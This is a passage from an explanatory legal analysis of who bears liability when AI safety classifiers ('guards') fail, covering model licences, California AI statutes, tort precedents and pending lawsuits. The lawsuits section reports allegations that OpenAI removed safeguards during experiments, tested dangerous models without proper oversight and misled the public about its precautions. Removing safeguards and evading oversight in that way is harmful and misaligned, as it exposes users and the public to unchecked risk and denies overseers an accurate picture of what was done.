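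There is also a choice between fault-based and strict liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict liability for companies deploying AI agents could deter their use if the companies can't manage or insure the risk. A fault-based rule would spare a company that had taken reasonable care. But it would leave an injured person without compensation when everyone had been careful, and it would require claimants to show what tests a competent company should have run.

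A fault-based rule would be most useful as an addition, to cover careless deployers and harms such as discrimination. Applying it to every volunteer who publishes a model would probably discourage useful work, so legislators could limit it to large developers and organisations that deploy guards professionally. It would add little to the student's claim against the tutoring company, which is already liable without fault.

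## Licences and United States law

A company that downloads a guard accepts a licence, the contract that sets the conditions for using, changing and sharing the guard. Nobody negotiates these terms, and a free guard usually comes with no other agreement. In the United States, the licence and state law largely determine what the company can demand if the guard fails and what an injured person can claim.

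### Four licences compared

Meta licenses Llama Guard 4 under its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), and Google licenses ShieldGemma under its *Gemma Terms of Use*. IBM and OpenAI release their guards under a general software licence, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*. NVIDIA releases Nemotron 3.5 under OpenMDW 1.1, a newer licence written for AI models. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted OpenMDW 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on behalf of the Linux Foundation, which maintains the licence.

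| Licence | What anyone sharing the model must pass on | Warranty | Who bears liability | Duty to disclose weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | The licence with its use policy, a notice and a "Built with Llama" credit | None | Meta excludes lost profits and indirect losses, and the licensee covers outsiders' claims against Meta | The licensee must tell end users about known dangers |
| Gemma | The terms, a notice, a record of changes and enforceable limits on use | None | Google excludes all damages to the licensee | None |
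| Apache 2.0 | The licence, existing notices and a record of changes | None | Contributors exclude damages to the licensee | None |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | The licence and notices of origin | None, even for hidden defects | The model's providers exclude all liability | None, and the user is responsible for any checks |

None of the four obliges a guard's developer to disclose a weakness, correct it or warn anyone. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) contains the only disclosure duty, which falls on the customer. It forbids licensees to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI systems. A tutoring company that knew its Llama-based guard missed indirect messages about self-harm would have to tell its users, but Meta wouldn't have to tell the tutoring company. Because the duty covers only known dangers, it gives companies an incentive not to test for them.

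Google's liability clause excludes both direct and indirect losses, while Meta's does not list direct losses among its exclusions. A customer might therefore try to recover the cost of replacing a faulty guard from Meta, though it would struggle to find a promise that Meta had broken. Meta also requires customers to indemnify it, meaning they must reimburse it for any third party's claim arising from their use of the model.

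Meta's policy also withholds the licence for multimodal Llama 4 models from companies based in the EU. Llama Guard 4 classifies images as well as text, so these companies apparently can't run it themselves, although they can use someone else's product that contains it.

A paid guard may still include components covered by these terms. CrowdStrike, for example, reproduces the Llama 3.1 licence in the documentation for its commercial AI security product. Its customers may negotiate better promises from CrowdStrike, but Meta gives CrowdStrike no warranty under that licence to back them.

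### Three sets of terms for Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA lists OpenMDW 1.1, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy for its Nemotron 3.5 guard. All three apply because the guard is Google's Gemma model with NVIDIA's changes merged into it, and NVIDIA can't give away Google's rights.

OpenMDW lets people use the model "without restriction", but they still have to follow Google's limits. The February 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions in areas that affect people's rights or well-being, such as employment and housing. An employer that used Nemotron 3.5 to reject applicants with offensive cover letters could therefore comply with OpenMDW and still breach Google's policy. The employer could dispute that the ban applies, because Google lists it under content intended to mislead. If Google terminated the agreement, the employer would have to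 delete the whole guard, including NVIDIA's part.

The terms also differ on the guard's outputs. Suppose a company uses Nemotron 3.5 to label messages and trains its own guard on the labels. OpenMDW imposes no conditions on outputs. Google, however, counts a model as a derivative of Gemma if someone trains it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma, and Google's definition of outputs includes the outputs of derivatives. The new guard might therefore be subject to Google's restrictions even though it contains none of Google's weights.

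OpenMDW makes users "solely responsible" for investigating the model and clearing other people's rights in anything it contains. In a reply to Dolan, also titled *For Approval*, the lawyer Chestek (2026) objects that this could be read as a duty, and that a supplier could end the licence of a user who hadn't fulfilled it. Users can't clear rights in training material that nobody has disclosed, such as NVIDIA's internal images. The clause may be meant only to assign risk, but Chestek's reading is possible because the licence grants its permissions "subject to your compliance". Adding one sentence to the licence could rule out that reading.

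### Why a disclaimer doesn't bind an injured outsider

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Google and the Apache licence exclude liability "to you", meaning the licensee. OpenMDW's exclusion omits those words, but a student who never accepted the licence hasn't given up her right to sue NVIDIA. She would still have to show that NVIDIA owed her a duty and breached it, or that it supplied a defective product.

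Meta's indemnity doesn't prevent such a lawsuit either, but it may change who ultimately pays. Suppose a family wins $500,000 from Meta because Llama Guard 4 missed a student's messages. Meta could ask the tutoring company to reimburse it. California law governs the licence, and courts there usually refuse to apply a general indemnity to a company's own active negligence unless the contract clearly says so. The tutoring company would therefore have a good defence if Meta's carelessness had caused the weakness.

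Disclaimers have limits even between the two companies. California's Civil Code voids contract terms that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, so a developer that lied about its guard's test results could not rely on an "as is" clause.

### California's training-data law

California has three AI statutes in force that might apply to guards. The first, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 categories of information.

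*I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can count as a developer. Perkins Coie, another law firm, notes that the duty to describe training data covers the data "used by the developer". The maker of a guard would therefore describe its own examples but not the base model's training text. This rule suits guards better than the EU's compute threshold, which exempts small fine-tuners.

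California's AB 2013 may not cover most guards. The California Legislature (2024) defined generative AI as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content", such as text or images, that resembles its training data. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" hardly fits that definition. Nemotron 3.5 comes closer because it can write out its reasoning. The law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, which includes resisting malicious or illegal actions. That exemption might cover a jailbreak filter but probably not a filter for rude comments.

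The maker of a dataset has duties under AB 2013 only if it also develops a covered system. NVIDIA did both, but a university group that published only labelled prompts would have no duties under the law.

A guard's developer could comply with the statute without disclosing error rates or known weaknesses, the information a buyer most needs. The disclosure categories include the types of labels and the use of synthetic data. Conventus Law notes that the statute doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

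Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data disclosure law. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. Sokhansanj also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had to show it was likely to succeed.

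xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in the case, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that the public needs more transparency about these systems. The case could affect guards that AB 2013 doesn't cover, because a broad ruling for xAI would make it harder for any state to require disclosure of labels or training data.

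### The autonomy defence and the frontier law

The second statute, AB 316, also took effect on 1 January 2026. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, it prevents defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This covers the maker of a small guard, a customer that retunes it and a company that deploys it. It does not clearly cover the maker of a dataset, since supplying examples may not count as developing the AI.

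AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, and the injured person still has to prove a claim under other law. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another party. A chatbot company therefore can't argue that its guard acted autonomously, but it can argue that the supplier labelled the training data badly. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without a special statute. Blycha and colleagues describe how it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

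The third statute, SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A guard built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes less than a hundredth of that, so building one does not bring a developer under the statute. SB 53 does not cover dataset makers either.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. A large developer that relied on a guard to stop users from getting help with biological weapons might have to describe that guard in its framework, but it would not have to describe one that missed a teenager's messages about self-harm.

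A dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint about one of OpenAI's model releases. The law's definitions may change, because a state department must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update them.

### Negligence and defective components

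For most injuries involving a guard, the injured person would have to rely on tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on compensation for harm. To prove negligence, the person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury.

In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the leading American case, a driver was injured when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. The driver had no contract with Buick because he had bought the car from a dealer, but New York's highest court still held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could be negligent if it deployed a downloaded guard without testing it on a few hundred relevant messages.

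The guard's maker can also be negligent, for example if it ignored signs that its annotators had mislabelled threats. A warning may help its defence, because California courts sometimes accept that a supplier met its duty by warning a knowledgeable customer, if the supplier could reasonably rely on that customer to protect the people at risk. As under the EU's rules, a specific warning would help more than a vague one.

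In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that the maker of a finished car can't escape strict product liability by tracing a defect to a supplier's part. The supplier is also liable if its part was defective and caused the injury. A supplier of a sound part normally isn't liable just because someone else used the part badly, unless the supplier substantially helped to integrate it into the product.

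Suppose a company uses IBM's Granite Guardian to screen messages in Portuguese. IBM says it trained and tested the guard only in English, so it could argue that it supplied a sound component and the company misused it. That argument would be much weaker if IBM's engineers had helped set up the product for Brazilian customers. If the guard missed ordinary threats in English because of bad labels, the guard itself might be defective.

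Courts have not settled whether to treat AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed, including one against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

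Developers may also argue that the usual test for a design defect doesn't suit AI. According to the National Law Review, they could point out that nobody can link a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. This argument seems weaker for guards, because a claimant can run another guard, or the same one at a different threshold, on the same messages and compare the misses and false alarms. The comparison is reasonably good evidence of whether a safer design was available.

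Filter makers have more protection against claims about false alarms than against claims about missed material. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields certain providers that supply the technical means to block objectionable material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied this protection to a maker of security software. The provision might also protect the supplier of a hosted guard that blocked harmless posts, but it doesn't cover claims about harmful material that a filter let through.

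The amount an injured person can collect from one company also depends on whether the companies were negligent or strictly liable. Suppose a California jury awards a student $200,000 for medical costs and $300,000 for suffering, and assigns 60% of the fault to the chatbot company and 40% to the guard's maker. If both were negligent, each would be liable for all the medical costs but only its own share of the damages for suffering. If the guard's maker were bankrupt, the student could collect $380,000 from the chatbot company ($200,000 plus $180,000) and would lose the remaining $120,000. If both were strictly liable for the same defective product, she could collect the full $500,000 from the chatbot company.

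### What the current lawsuits are about

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and misled the public about its precautions.

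The case concerns OpenAI's own safeguards, not a guard it bought from another company. California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim over conduct that endangers the community. It seeks penalties and court orders, so the case won't decide how a supplier and its customer share compensation for an injury. But if false assurances about safeguards count as unfair competition, a supplier that exaggerated its guard's accuracy could face a similar claim.

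Other plaintiffs are also asking courts to order better safeguards. In November several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A Californian user is seeking damages, as well as safeguards for other users (Tech Justice Law Project, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026).

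Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026), the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. A ruling on strict liability could help people injured by other AI products. But this suit, too, is mainly against the company that built the chatbot and sold it to the public.

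An employment case bears more directly on suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose AI screened applications for employers. Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 a federal court let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A guard supplier that decided which users to ban on its customers' behalf might face a similar argument. The theory would be much harder to apply to a developer that only published a model for download.

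### Federal proposals

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
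| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for certain harms |

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face well but a guard's mistake less well, because a guard that passes a harmful message hasn't acted against anyone, and the injured person may be the chatbot's user rather than a third party. If an AI agent harmed an outsider after a guard bought from another company failed to stop it, the agent's developer would be the more obvious defendant. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

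### Whether liability belongs upstream or with the deployer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For guards, who that is depends on the defect. Suppose 1,000 companies use a guard trained on badly labelled examples. Its maker could relabel them and retrain the guard for $50,000. If each customer spent $2,000 on tests to find the weakness, the total would be $2 million and the labels would still be wrong. But a customer that sets the guard's threshold too high can correct the mistake in minutes, while the maker would have to inspect 1,000 products to find it.

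Supporters of upstream liability can also point out that a small deployer may be unable to pay for a serious injury. The guard's maker has the labelling records and can spread the cost of insurance over many customers. A few lawsuits against a major supplier could improve thousands of products.

The case for deployer liability is that the deployer chose the guard and knows its own users. Deployers would also have less reason to test the guard themselves if they expected the supplier to pay, and developers might stop publishing free guards if each one exposed them to unlimited claims.

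American tort law can already divide fault this way, and AB 316 does not rule this out. The licences are a bigger obstacle, because a company that must indemnify its supplier may end up paying for the supplier's mistakes. Legislators could make indemnity clauses unenforceable where a large commercial developer's own carelessness caused the fault, and clearly exempt volunteers and university groups. Some companies might then withdraw their free guards, though Google already publishes ShieldGemma without requiring customers to indemnify it.
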